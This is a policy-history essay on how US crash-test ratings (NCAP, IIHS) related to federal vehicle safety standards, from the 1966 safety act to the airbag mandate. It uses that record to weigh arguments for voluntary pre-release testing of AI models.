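# How US crash-test ratings actually related to federal vehicle safety mandates, and what that implies for voluntary AI testing

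## Ratings, standards and the claim that one grew into the other

New cars in the United States face two kinds of safety test. The first checks whether a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set the minimum performance a new car must reach before its maker may sell it. The second produces a published rating, such as the government's one to five stars, which lets buyers compare cars. No law requires a maker to achieve a particular rating. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, writes the standards and also runs a ratings scheme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by auto insurers, also crash-tests and rates cars but cannot make rules.

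People who think about how to test artificial intelligence have taken an interest in this history because of a story often told about it. In this story, crash tests began as a voluntary effort. Researchers and insurers wrecked cars and published what they found, buyers paid attention, and makers improved their designs to keep up with each other. By the time the government stepped in, there were test methods that everyone understood, evidence about which features saved lives, and a good number of cars on the road that already had them, so writing the features into law was a small step.

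### Who tells the story, and what hangs on it

The legal scholar Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, tells a version of it to argue for an independent body that would measure AI models. By his account, academic crash-injury research persuaded makers to install safer door latches with no legal mandate behind it. Insurers then scaled up the method by founding IIHS in 1959, and IIHS pushed makers towards features that "became the basis for federal regulation". Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, stress the calendar instead: insurers set up IIHS "nearly a decade before federal action". (All three work for or advise a company that is building standards and risk models for AI insurance.)

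The claim has some support. IIHS says its early bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standard, and its tests of fuel tanks in rear-end crashes led to new federal rules on leaks. But the institute's founding date is weaker evidence than Trout and colleagues suggest. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the institute was first set up to support other people's safety work. It became a research organisation a decade later under William Haddon, who had already served as the first federal highway safety chief. The bumper and fuel-tank tests came after that change, when a federal regulator was already in place to act on them, and the institute issued its first crash-test ratings in 1995.

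Not everyone who makes the car comparison prefers voluntary schemes. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses IIHS to argue for compulsory liability insurance, reasoning that insurers have an interest in accurate ratings because they pay the claims.

Whether the car ratings or the federal mandates came first matters a good deal to anyone designing a voluntary programme. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that the major American AI developers now voluntarily let a government body test their models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued for voluntary testing because they thought the administration had no authority to require it. If car ratings grew into mandates, a programme like this might also start without legal power and gain it later. If the legal power came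 first, the ratings developed alongside a regulator that could already compel manufacturers, and their success is weaker evidence about a programme without one.

### A floor and a scale

The safety statute, as reprinted in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), defines a standard as "a minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance". Each standard has to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that compliance is decided by measurement rather than an inspector's opinion. More than 60 were in force when NHTSA (2020) described the system. One test under FMVSS 208, which covers occupant protection in a crash, puts a belted dummy the size of an average man through a crash at up to 35 mph, and measurements such as chest compression must stay under fixed limits. The result is pass or fail, so a buyer does not learn how far below the limits a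 car stayed. Under the statute, a manufacturer whose car meets the standards is still subject to ordinary liability for injuries.

A mandate is any legal requirement that every new vehicle of a given class must meet. Congress can write one into a statute, or NHTSA can issue one as a standard. NHTSA does not need a new vote in Congress for each standard, because the safety act of 1966 ordered the government to set vehicle standards and left it to decide, within limits, what they should be.

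A rating has no pass mark. In NCAP's frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph, and the stars for each front-seat occupant represent a chance of serious injury. On NHTSA's published scale, five stars mean a chance below 10%, four mean 10 to 15%, three mean 15 to 20%, two mean 20 to 40%, and one star means anything higher. (The stars were introduced in 1993, according to CarGurus' *What You Need to Know About Crash Tests*.) A dealer can lawfully sell a one-star car as long as it meets federal safety standards.

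Rating tests and compliance tests may use much the same crash. According to a 2004 edition of NHTSA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency then ran its frontal compliance test at 30 mph and its rating test at 35 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the car in the rating test had to absorb about 36% more energy. The belted test in FMVSS 208 now also goes up to 35 mph. However, NHTSA responds to a poor rating test by publishing a low score, whereas the maker may have to recall a car that fails a compliance test.

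NCAP does use a cut-off for driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. On its website, NHTSA puts a checkmark beside each model whose system meets its criteria. A car does not need the checkmark to be legal. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) calls NCAP "a consumer information program, not a compliance program".

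### How a car gets to market

The US government does not approve cars before they go on sale. Under a system called self-certification, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the government checks samples afterwards. The steps below come from NHTSA's 2020 notice and *OVSC Mission*, the agency's description of its compliance office.

1. The maker satisfies itself that the car meets every standard in force on the date of manufacture. It does not have to run the government's own test. A simulation or an engineering analysis is enough, if the maker has taken reasonable care.
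2. The maker fixes a label to the car certifying that it complies. Dealers can now sell it.
3. Each year NHTSA selects vehicles for checking, buys them from dealers through competitive bids, and sends them to independent laboratories under contract. It has run these checks since 1968.
4. If a car appears to fail, the maker can examine it, go through the data and question the laboratory's staff. A NHTSA engineer then analyses the results, and the agency decides whether to open a full investigation.
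5. If the evidence holds up, NHTSA tells the maker that a recall is in order. In a recall the maker must notify owners and repair the car, replace it or refund the price, free of charge, as the reference site PolicyRisk summarises the statute. A maker that resists faces an initial finding against it, a public hearing and then a final decision by the head of the agency.

Federal safety standards therefore rely on manufacturers' own assurances more than the term "mandate" might suggest, and that reliance grew slightly in 2020. Google had asked NHTSA about a car without a steering wheel. The standard for electronic stability control (ESC), a system that brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power to stop a skid, calls for a machine to turn the steering wheel. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that a manufacturer could not certify a car the agency had no way of testing. In 2020 it withdrew that position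 and let manufacturers certify such cars in good faith.

IIHS plays no part in any of these steps. It does not certify anything in the legal sense, although Weil writes of "IIHS certification". It publishes scores, and a car with its worst score can stay on sale.

### Who picks the cars

The automakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes NCAP as voluntary but grants that it can significantly influence vehicle design. Calling it voluntary is partly fair but also misleading, because automakers do not volunteer their cars for the crash tests.

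NHTSA chooses which cars to crash. It looks for models that are expected to sell in large numbers or that have a redesigned structure or improved safety equipment, and for the 2025 model year it picked 37. It then buys the cars from dealerships around the country. A later edition of NHTSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* corrects the common belief that manufacturers supply them. The result goes on the window sticker that every new car must by law display, so a manufacturer cannot keep a bad score out of the showroom. If NHTSA has not tested the car, the sticker says "Not Rated".

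IIHS works in much the same way. It buys cars from dealers "just like an ordinary consumer", according to IIHS's *About our tests*, and a maker pays for the car only when it has asked for a test outside the regular schedule. Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* describes makers reimbursing IIHS for a car when they want the model considered for the institute's Top Safety Pick award and it is not in line for testing.

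Crash-testing a car doesn't require the maker's consent. Anyone with the money can buy a car and drive it into a wall, and a company that sells to the public has no practical way to prevent this. The maker's response to the score is voluntary. It can strengthen the car to earn another star or accept the rating. An AI developer has a different kind of freedom, because it can refuse the test itself by declining to hand over an unreleased model.

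The picture has become less clear as the ratings have spread beyond crashes. NHTSA awards checkmarks for driver assistance largely because makers attest that their systems pass. The agency spot-checks some of these claims, and named five vehicles for checking in the 2025 model year. It extended the same approach to pedestrian protection for 2027 models. Makers that submit nothing get no credit. *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports the first pedestrian results, which credited 102 models from 10 makers.

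IIHS also accepts makers' data for some of its ratings. *Verified manufacturer tests* (IIHS, 2024) describes a policy under which a company can submit video, photographs and sensor readings from its own crash test, which the institute checks before it assigns a score. IIHS accepts such data mainly from makers with a track record, and does not accept it for headlights or for the newer version of its main frontal test. For ratings based on this data, the maker's cooperation does matter somewhat, though IIHS can still buy the car and crash it.

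### Two questions about order

The popular story runs together two claims that need separate evidence, and the two AI articles happen to lean on one each.

Trout and colleagues make an institutional claim, that the private tester existed before the federal regulator did. Checking it means comparing when the government gained the power to mandate with when anyone began publishing ratings. Congress passed the safety act in September 1966, and the first standard, on seat belt assemblies, took effect on 1 March 1967, according to NHTSA. NHTSA ran its first rating tests in 1979, and IIHS published its first crash ratings in 1995. The power to mandate therefore came 13 years before the first government rating, so the popular story has the order of mandates and ratings backwards. Even the government's ratings began with a law, a 1972 act of Congress on consumer information about cars.

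Frazier claims that makers adopted particular features, such as a better door latch, and that federal rules followed. That can be true of one feature and false of another, whichever institution came first, so each feature's history has to be checked separately. Some voluntary fitting probably comes at least before a rating, because one of NHTSA's four conditions for adding anything to NCAP is that vehicle designs for it already exist.

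The order of events is also weaker evidence than it looks. A carmaker might fit a device because a rating rewards it, because customers want it anyway, or because a rule requiring it is clearly coming. Only the first reason fits the popular story well. In the third case, the expected mandate prompts the change before it formally exists, and a count of which cars had the feature in which year would not reveal that.

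### Timeline, 1964 to 2026

| Year | Laws and standards | Ratings and voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Congress orders safety standards for cars that the federal government buys | |
| 1966 | Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | |
| 1967 | First federal standard takes effect (FMVSS 209, seat belt assemblies) | |
| 1968 | Federal compliance testing begins | |
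| 1969 | | IIHS becomes a research organisation |
| 1970 | Congress establishes NHTSA | |
| 1972 | | Congress passes the law behind the government's ratings |
| 1979 | | NCAP begins frontal crash tests |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags | |
| 1993 | | NHTSA introduces star ratings |
| 1995 | | IIHS issues its first crash-test ratings |
| 2000 | | NCAP adds rollover ratings |
| 2007 | NHTSA issues the ESC standard | |
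| 2013 | | NCAP adds rear-view cameras; IIHS begins rating front crash prevention |
| 2014 | NHTSA issues the rear-view camera rule | |
| 2015 | | Ten carmakers pledge to make AEB standard |
| 2024 | NHTSA issues the AEB standard | |
| 2026 | | NHTSA publishes its first pedestrian-protection results |

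## The 1966 safety act and the first federal standards

American engineers were writing safety specifications for cars well before the federal government could impose them on every manufacturer. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which sets technical standards for the industry, issued its first standard for side-door latches in November 1962. General Motors had already set up a safety department around 1950, Chrysler had followed about two years later, and Ford had appointed its first safety engineer in 1955. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, backed this work partly because he thought the government might intervene if the industry did nothing, though a federal regulator was still a decade away.

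Bunch and Kubacki doubt that the commitment was very strong. By their account, manufacturers nearly always chose styling over safety when the two conflicted, and believed that buyers would not pay for safer designs.

### Rules before the act

Some narrow legal requirements also came before 1966. Illinois was the first state to require front seat belts in new cars, and about 30 others had similar laws by the 1966 model year, according to *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards* (1976), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress passed a law on the quality of brake fluid in 1962 and another on the quality of seat belts in December 1963. These laws applied only to brake fluid and belts sold across state lines, and did not require manufacturers to install anything. When the Commerce Department published its belt standards in the Federal Register (1964), it planned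 to add requirements on matters such as corroded hardware and dusty retractors after consulting SAE, the industry and consumers.

The more important step used the government's buying power. Congressman Kenneth Roberts of Alabama opened hearings on car safety in 1956, and in 1964 Congress passed Public Law 88-515. It barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices specified by its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). Vehicles for combat and military training were exempt. GSA had a year to publish its specifications, and manufacturers then had a year and 90 days before the rule took effect. Manufacturers could lawfully ignore the specifications, and if they did, they would lose only their sales to the government.

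GSA published 17 specifications for 1967 model-year cars on 30 June 1965. GAO notes that many of them drew on test methods and performance levels that SAE and similar bodies had already developed. The specifications took effect on 28 September 1966, according to the catalogue entry for GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965).

President Johnson had signed the safety act 19 days before that date. Manufacturers had spent more than a year preparing to meet the purchasing rules, but Congress voted before the rules had applied to a single purchase. The popular story might suggest a trial period in which the government ran a fleet of safer cars, liked the results and then extended the requirements to everyone, but there was no time for one.

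### Nader, Ribicoff and the votes in Congress

In November 1965 the consumer activist Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused car manufacturers of putting style ahead of safety. Among other criticisms, he argued that the Chevrolet Corvair was unstable in corners at medium speed. General Motors' public fight with Nader drew attention to vehicle safety. The National Safety Council estimated that road accidents had killed 49,000 people in 1965.

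According to the University of Delaware Library's account, Johnson called for a traffic safety act on 2 March 1966, and the chairmen of the two commerce committees introduced the administration's bills the same day. The large manufacturers at first resisted, blaming drivers and bad roads. Senator Abraham Ribicoff criticized the bill for giving the government only "discretionary" authority over safety standards, which an administration could have held and never used. He wanted mandatory standards, and the Senate committee rewrote the bill to require them by fixed dates, despite the industry's opposition. The Senate passed it 76 to 0 on 24 June, and the House passed its own version 371 to 0 on 17 August. Johnson signed the final act on 9 September.

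### What the act required

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" federal motor vehicle safety standards. The act requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. It does not define "practicable", but it requires the Secretary to consider whether a standard is reasonable and appropriate for the particular type of vehicle. It defines safety as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. Courts later had to interpret "objective terms" in the dispute over airbags.

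Anyone whom a new standard would harm could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Congress gave the Secretary until 31 January 1967, less than five months after the signing, to issue the first standards, which had to be "based upon existing safety standards". That wording and the short deadline left the Secretary little choice but to borrow. New and revised standards were due a year later.

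The act made it illegal to sell a new vehicle that failed to meet a standard in force when it was built. The fine was up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series of violations. At the maximum fine, a manufacturer reached the ceiling after 400 cars, and $400,000 was a modest sum for a company the size of General Motors. The government's stronger tool was probably the power to ask a court to stop sales. Its inspectors could also enter factories and examine records.

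Manufacturers that discovered a safety defect had to write to buyers by certified mail, describing the defect, the risk and the repair. If the government found the defect first, it could order the manufacturer to send the letter. The act also made manufacturers buy back or fix faulty cars that dealers had not yet sold, but for cars already on the road it required only the notice. The University of Delaware Library says manufacturers had to pay for the repairs, but the text of the act does not require this for cars already on the road. Owners gained the right to free recall repairs later.

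The act also barred states from enforcing a safety standard that differed from a federal one on the same aspect of performance, although any government could still set higher standards for the cars it bought for itself. In the same act, Congress called for a rating as well, ordering the Secretary to create a quality grading system for tyres within two years to help buyers make "an informed choice".

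### Where the first standards came from

The new safety agency proposed its standards on 3 December 1966 and published the final versions on 3 February 1967. Most applied to cars built from 1 January 1968. Hollowell and Hackney note in *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness* that the exception was the seat belt standard, FMVSS 209, which was already in force by then. This standard probably needed no lead time because the act had kept the existing belt rules in force as though the Secretary had issued them under the new power.

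Bunch and Kubacki list the origin of 22 original standards for passenger cars. Grouped by source, they look like this:

| Main source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSA purchasing rules | 16 | Steering columns, door latches, fuel tanks, mirrors |
| SAE standards | 2 | Windscreen defrosting, brake hoses |
| American Standards Association | 1 | Window glass |
| Commerce Department rules | 1 | Seat belt assemblies |
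| Existing industry practice | 1 | Seat belt installation |
| No supporting research | 1 | Wheel nuts, wheel discs and hub caps |

The count for GSA includes the lighting standard, which combined a purchasing rule with an SAE standard. The standard in the last row, which came closest to being original, banned "spinner" hub caps and other winged projections that could injure pedestrians and cyclists. The industry thought it frivolous.

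Bunch and Kubacki say the industry approved of all the other original standards, most of which its cars already met. Their evidence is not independent, because it comes from an informal paper by Arch Doty, who had followed safety standards for the manufacturers' trade association until he retired in 1977. The industry also objected more at the time than this account suggests. It went to court over the first version of FMVSS 201, on padding and other protection inside the car, and the government dropped that version and wrote another with the industry's help. Ford told the agency in January 1967 that it supported the act's purpose, but that manufacturers could not make many of the changes in the time allowed.

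The government sometimes added to the requirements it borrowed. In July 1966, GSA published a purchasing specification for fuel systems, which took effect on 13 October 1967. NHTSA later said that FMVSS 301 replaced it on 1 January 1968, 80 days after it took effect. According to GAO, the new standard added a requirement for fuel tank connections.

### Steering columns

The steering column in an older car was essentially a rigid pole fixed to the front of the car. A head-on crash threw the driver forward onto it while the crumpling front end pushed it back towards the driver's chest. Its replacement had tubes that slid into one another and a part, such as crushable mesh, that gave way at a controlled force.

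Manufacturers developed the impact-absorbing steering column themselves. Bunch and Kubacki say that crash research, mainly at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, showed how much a better column could achieve. They describe more than eight years of development by the industry, led by a division of General Motors, which seems inconsistent with their remark that the industry spent hardly anything on safety research. GSA then wrote a purchasing specification, *Impact absorbing steering wheel and column displacement for automotive vehicles* (1965). *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a history and evaluation written for NHTSA, finds that the two federal standards on steering columns basically incorporated a revised version of this specification and also drew on SAE practices. In the main test, a block shaped like an adult torso strikes the steering assembly at 15 mph, and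 the force on the block must not exceed 2,500 pounds.

According to Kahane, all 1967 cars that General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors built in North America had the new steering columns, though Bunch and Kubacki say only some Chryslers did. Every 1968 car had one, even though the standard took effect partway through that model year. Carmakers therefore fitted the columns before the standard required them, but federal purchasing rules may have influenced that decision. 1967 was the first model year in which a car needed an impact-absorbing steering assembly to qualify for federal purchase. General Motors had the technology ready, but we can't tell from the dates whether it would have fitted the columns to every car that year without the purchasing rule.

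Kahane estimated that the new steering column reduced driver deaths in frontal crashes by 12.1%, saving about 1,300 lives a year once every car had one. That figure is the average of two comparisons between 1966 and 1968 models. The first used front-seat passengers as a control because a steering column does little for them. In frontal crashes, 2.02 drivers died for every passenger who died in the older cars and 1.76 in the newer ones, a fall of 13%. The second used drivers killed in side and rear impacts as the control and gave a fall of 11.1%.

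Light trucks show what happened without a mandate. The steering standards did not cover them until September 1981. Volkswagen's van apparently had an energy-absorbing column in 1970, and all Jeep and General Motors light trucks had one by 1973, but some other models went without until the legal deadline. The change took about two model years in cars and more than ten in trucks. Part of the delay may have been technical, since some large vans had nearly vertical columns that were hard to redesign. Still, manufacturers left the technology out of some trucks even though it was proven and already on sale in their own cars. GAO's *Unwarranted Delays by the Department of Transportation To Improve Light Truck Safety* (1978) describes a broader version of this pattern, in which cars became noticeably safer after the first standards but light trucks did not, possibly in part because they were exempt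 from some of the rules.

Borrowing from the industry also had a drawback. The government proposed tougher limits for steering columns in 1967 and again in 1970, when it wanted to raise the test speed to 20 mph. Manufacturers objected both times and the government gave way, so the level the industry had already reached remained the legal minimum.

### Door locks and windscreens

Frazier's example of manufacturers adopting safer door latches without a mandate holds up well. Researchers in the 1950s found that car doors often burst open in crashes and that people thrown out were in much greater danger than those who stayed inside. American manufacturers introduced safety latches in their 1955 and 1956 models. SAE issued a latch standard in 1962, then nearly doubled the required strength and added a hinge standard in 1965. GSA issued a purchasing specification, *Safety door latches and hinges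 for automotive vehicles* (1965). Kahane writes that the government then "essentially incorporated" the two SAE standards into FMVSS 206.

In crash records from the period, a door opened in 43% of crashes involving cars from before the 1956 model year. The figure was 28% for 1956–61 models, 23% for 1962–63, 17% for 1964–66 and 12% for 1967–68. Most of the improvement therefore came before either the purchasing rules or the federal standard took effect. Kahane says the benefit in lives saved is difficult to compute, because door latches improved gradually while other things, above all the size of cars, were also changing.

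Windscreens are an even clearer case of manufacturers moving first. Older laminated glass tore when a head struck it at around 13 mph, and the edges badly cut people's faces. Glass and car companies developed a version with a thicker plastic layer that bulged instead of tearing. Ford fitted it to the 1965 Thunderbird, and every American-made car had it from the 1966 model year, two years before FMVSS 205 took effect. Kahane reports that the new glass cut the rate of serious facial lacerations from windscreens by 74% but had little effect on deaths. The federal standard drew mainly on an existing industry code and required what every domestic manufacturer was already doing.

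### Seat belts

The seat belt standards had more varied origins. Manufacturers began offering factory-fitted lap belts as an option on some cars in 1956. According to Bunch and Kubacki, FMVSS 208, the federal standard on installing belts, originally copied the "current practice of industry". But by the 1966 model year roughly 30 states required front belts, and a manufacturer selling nationwide had good reason to fit them everywhere. The industry practice that the federal government copied was therefore in considerable part the result of state law. The standard for the belts themselves came from the Commerce Department's rules under the 1963 act, and the standard for their anchorages came from GSA.

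The federal belt mandate mostly extended and unified requirements that other legislatures and agencies had already imposed. It did not require anyone to wear the belts, and as late as 1977–79 only 3 to 7% of front-seat passengers did.

### Specifications rather than scores

The first standards are the best evidence for the view that voluntary work leads to mandates. Industry engineers developed a technology and a test for it, the government required the vehicles it bought to pass the test, and within a few years the test was mandatory for all manufacturers. Door latches followed this route almost exactly. Without the earlier work, the agency could not have proposed and issued some 20 standards within five months of the act. People who want voluntary work on AI testing to provide a basis for regulation can fairly cite this history.

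The standards that followed this route were specifications, however. SAE standards specified how strong a latch should be, and GSA rules specified which cars purchasing officers could accept. Neither showed the public whether a Ford was safer than a Chevrolet. The system did not depend on shoppers preferring safer cars, and according to Bunch and Kubacki, manufacturers doubted that they would. The pressure came from professional engineers, state legislatures and the federal government, a very large customer with a statutory duty to be selective.

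The idea of turning purchasing rules into something like a rating came up only after the mandates were in place. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, urged GSA to resume writing advanced standards for government cars. The board wanted these standards to use "grades and labels", which the Department of Transportation could then consider extending to all vehicles as consumer information. It saw government purchases as a way to try out safety levels above the legal minimum.

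### Lives saved before and after 1968

Kahane concludes that vehicle safety technology had little effect before the first federal standards. It saved an estimated 115 lives in 1960, when a small number of people used lap belts, 251 in 1965 and 509 in 1967. The estimate rose to 816 in 1968, the first year of the standards, and had passed 4,000 by 1978. The technology prevented 0.4% of the occupant deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks in 1960, 1.25% in 1967 and 1.9% in 1968.

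Kahane's estimates include lives saved by a technology whether the manufacturer fitted it under a standard or years ahead of one, so some of the 816 lives counted for 1968 were saved by equipment fitted voluntarily. The low figures for the mid-1960s are also a poor measure of how safe new cars were at the time, because most cars on the road were older. A windscreen or steering column introduced in 1966 or 1967 could save only a few people before 1968, but it went on saving people in the same cars through the 1970s. The estimates for these years are also less direct than later ones, because the national database of fatal crashes begins in 1975 and Kahane had to extend the model backwards.

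GAO's 1976 review avoids the problem of old cars by comparing model years. Using accident records from North Carolina and New York, it found 15 to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents involving 1966–68 models than in those involving earlier cars. The reduction was 25 to 30% for 1969 and 1970 models, and 1971–73 models showed little or no further gain. GAO assumed that changes in how badly people were hurt came mainly from safety standards, which may overstate the standards' effect. Its estimate of about 28,000 lives saved by 1974 is also roughly twice the total of Kahane's annual figures for 1966 to 1974.

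At least half of the improvement had appeared by the 1966–68 models, and manufacturers built most of those cars before the federal standards began to apply on 1 January 1968. This is evidence that cars became safer before the federal mandate took effect. But state laws required seat belts in many of the 1966 models, the 1967 models had to meet GSA's rules to qualify for federal orders, and manufacturers already knew the final standards when they built the 1968 models.

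## Airbags and the frontal-crash standard

FMVSS 208 at first only required manufacturers to install seat belts, which most people did not wear. Only 20 to 30% of occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used lap and shoulder belts together, according to the evidence in the federal appeals court ruling *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (6th Cir. 1972). Regulators therefore looked for "passive restraints", meaning devices that protect occupants without any action on their part. The two main candidates were the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which moves into place when the occupant shuts the door or the driver turns on the ignition.

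When a car hits a wall at 30 mph, its occupants stay in their seats for about the first 50 milliseconds while the front of the car crumples. In that time, sensors detect the crash, a control unit fires an inflator, and the airbag bursts out and fills. Vents then let the gas escape as the occupant sinks into the bag. Kahane notes that airbags of the 1980s and 1990s often began to inflate at 200 mph or more, which made them dangerous to anyone sitting too close.

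### The first automatic-protection rule

On 2 July 1969 the government announced that it was considering requiring airbags by January 1972. It published a formal proposal in May 1970 and a final rule that November, which set deadlines of July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the whole car. Manufacturers objected, and NHTSA reissued the rule in March 1971 with slightly later dates. An amendment in February 1972 let manufacturers use belts with an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the front occupants buckle up. That option would expire in August 1975, when every new car would need full automatic protection.

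The rule limited the forces that a crash could exert on a dummy's head, chest and upper legs. It did not mention airbags by name, and manufacturers could meet the limits however they liked. The central test was a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 mph. Full automatic protection also required passing angled, side and rollover tests. The manufacturers said that only an airbag could pass, and the court found nothing in the evidence to contradict them.

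### *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule. General Motors did not join them; it had announced in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have automatic protection as standard.

The Sixth Circuit rejected the challengers' most ambitious argument, that NHTSA could only require technology that already existed and was ready to install. The court reasoned that this limit would prevent the agency from ever requiring an improvement until manufacturers had made it voluntarily, which was the situation Congress had passed the 1966 act to end. A House committee had also turned down the industry's request to tie the pace of the standards to its own pace of innovation. The court accepted that airbags were practicable and left NHTSA to decide whether they were better than belts.

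The manufacturers won on the dummy. The court took the 1966 act's requirement of objective terms to mean that a test must give identical results when someone repeats it under identical conditions, with instruments rather than people deciding who has passed. NHTSA had borrowed its dummy from an SAE document called J963. The court found three faults in it:

- **Neck:** the specification allowed anything from a very stiff neck to a very flexible one, which changed the forces on the head.
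- **Chest:** two dummies could both meet the specification and still record very different chest decelerations in the same crash.
- **Head:** the document did not say precisely how to build the head, so the forces reaching the instrument inside it varied.

A manufacturer could therefore pass its own test, fail the government's with the same car because the two tests used different dummies that both met the specification, and then face penalties. SAE's committee had said in May 1971 that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA had claimed only that the dummy was the best available.

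The agency promised to publish a better specification later and, in the meantime, to disregard a failed government test if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused the failure. The court called the second promise "illusory" because it replaced a measurement with as many as three judgements by officials. It held that the government could require an industry to invent a safety device, but not to invent the test for that device at the same time.

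The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned against striking down the whole rule over a minor part, the test dummy. The judges replied that the injury limits and the test procedure were the core of the rule. The act left the choice of hardware to manufacturers, so a performance standard consisted of little else.

Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" meant only measurable, and that NHTSA could set the injury limits first and make the industry help develop the test. He predicted that the ruling would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely. The majority struck out only the paragraph specifying the dummy, but it ordered NHTSA to delay the automatic-protection requirement until a reasonable time after issuing a proper specification.

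### Specifying a dummy

NHTSA noted in 1971 that it could legally "freeze" a dummy's design with detailed drawings, because a dummy is a measuring instrument and not a product it regulates. After the ruling, fixing the design this way became its main task. In a spring 1973 letter published by NHTSA, Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar told Senator Warren Magnuson that the agency had proposed a new specification and had also proposed using the new dummy immediately for any manufacturer that chose automatic protection while it was still optional. That would allow General Motors to proceed with plans for up to 100,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year.

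The dummy specifications are now in Part 572 of the federal regulations, separate from the crash standard, and NHTSA is still refining them. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (1996) amended the design of the Hybrid III, a later dummy used for compliance tests. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025) revised the drawings for a smaller Hybrid III dummy. The chest jackets sold for that dummy did not match the official specification, and NHTSA wanted to limit variation between manufacturers' jackets. The Sixth Circuit had complained of much the same problem with dummies' chests 52 years earlier.

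### Interlocks, repeal and *State Farm*

The *Chrysler* ruling is a clear case of an immature measurement delaying a mandate, but it explains only part of the delay. The Supreme Court described the rest in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), where it counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject.

For the 1974 model year, most manufacturers chose the ignition interlock, and drivers hated it. Congress banned interlock requirements in 1974 and gave itself the power to veto any future standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than seat belts. In June 1976, the Department of Transportation (1976) scheduled a public hearing on the next step. That December, Secretary William Coleman concluded that automatic protection was technically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist it, so he suspended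 the requirement and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. The obstacle was political by then, so the dummy probably accounts for no more than the first three or four years of delay.

Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, dropped the demonstration within months. In 1977 he issued a rule requiring automatic protection in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. NHTSA expected 60% of new cars to have airbags and the rest to have automatic belts. But by 1981, manufacturers were planning to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a kind that owners could detach and leave detached. The Reagan administration reopened the matter because of the industry's economic troubles and repealed the rule in October 1981. NHTSA said it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

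State Farm and an association of insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 that NHTSA had not justified the repeal. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts would not work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, and that the agency had not devoted a single sentence to that option. The Court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, and that its choice of an ineffective belt was no reason to drop the standard. By five votes to four, the justices also found that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The dissenters thought the agency's explanation on belts was adequate, and added that a new administration was entitled to weigh the costs and benefits differently.

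NHTSA's doubts about detachable belts were partly right. In 1987 IIHS looked at 253 parked cars with automatic lap-and-shoulder belts and found that people had unbuckled more than 99% of the belts, which turned them into ordinary belts. Over 95% of the automatic belts that crossed only the chest were still connected. Manufacturers went on to sell about 14 million cars with automatic lap-and-shoulder belts and 17 million with the chest-only type.

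### The 1984 rule and the 1991 statute

On 17 July 1984 the government issued the rule that finally took effect. It required automatic protection in at least 10% of each manufacturer's 1987 cars and in all cars by the 1990 model year. The Department of Justice's *Geier v. American Honda*, a brief filed in a later lawsuit, explains why the rule did not require airbags in every car. Officials feared that some owners would disable airbags and others would not pay to replace them after a crash. They also worried that airbags in small cars could injure people who were not wearing belts, particularly children. They expected manufacturers to use a mix of devices, which would show which worked best.

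Congress ended that choice in 1991 by requiring airbags. The requirement applied to all cars from the 1998 model year and to light trucks a year later. Kahane's figures show how far manufacturers had moved by then:

| Model year | Airbags in new cars | Federal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 10,281 General Motors cars sold to the public | Belts; automatic protection optional |
| 1976–83 | None on offer | Belts; automatic protection optional |
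| 1987 | In 9% of the cars that had automatic protection | Automatic protection in at least 10% of cars |
| 1990 | Gaining, but over 70% of cars had automatic belts | Automatic protection in all cars |
| 1993 | Both front seats: 14% | Automatic protection in all cars |
| 1994 | Both front seats: 58% | Exemption for the passenger seat ended |
| 1995 | Both front seats: 90% | Automatic protection in all cars |
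| 1997 | Both front seats: 100% | Airbags required from the next model year |

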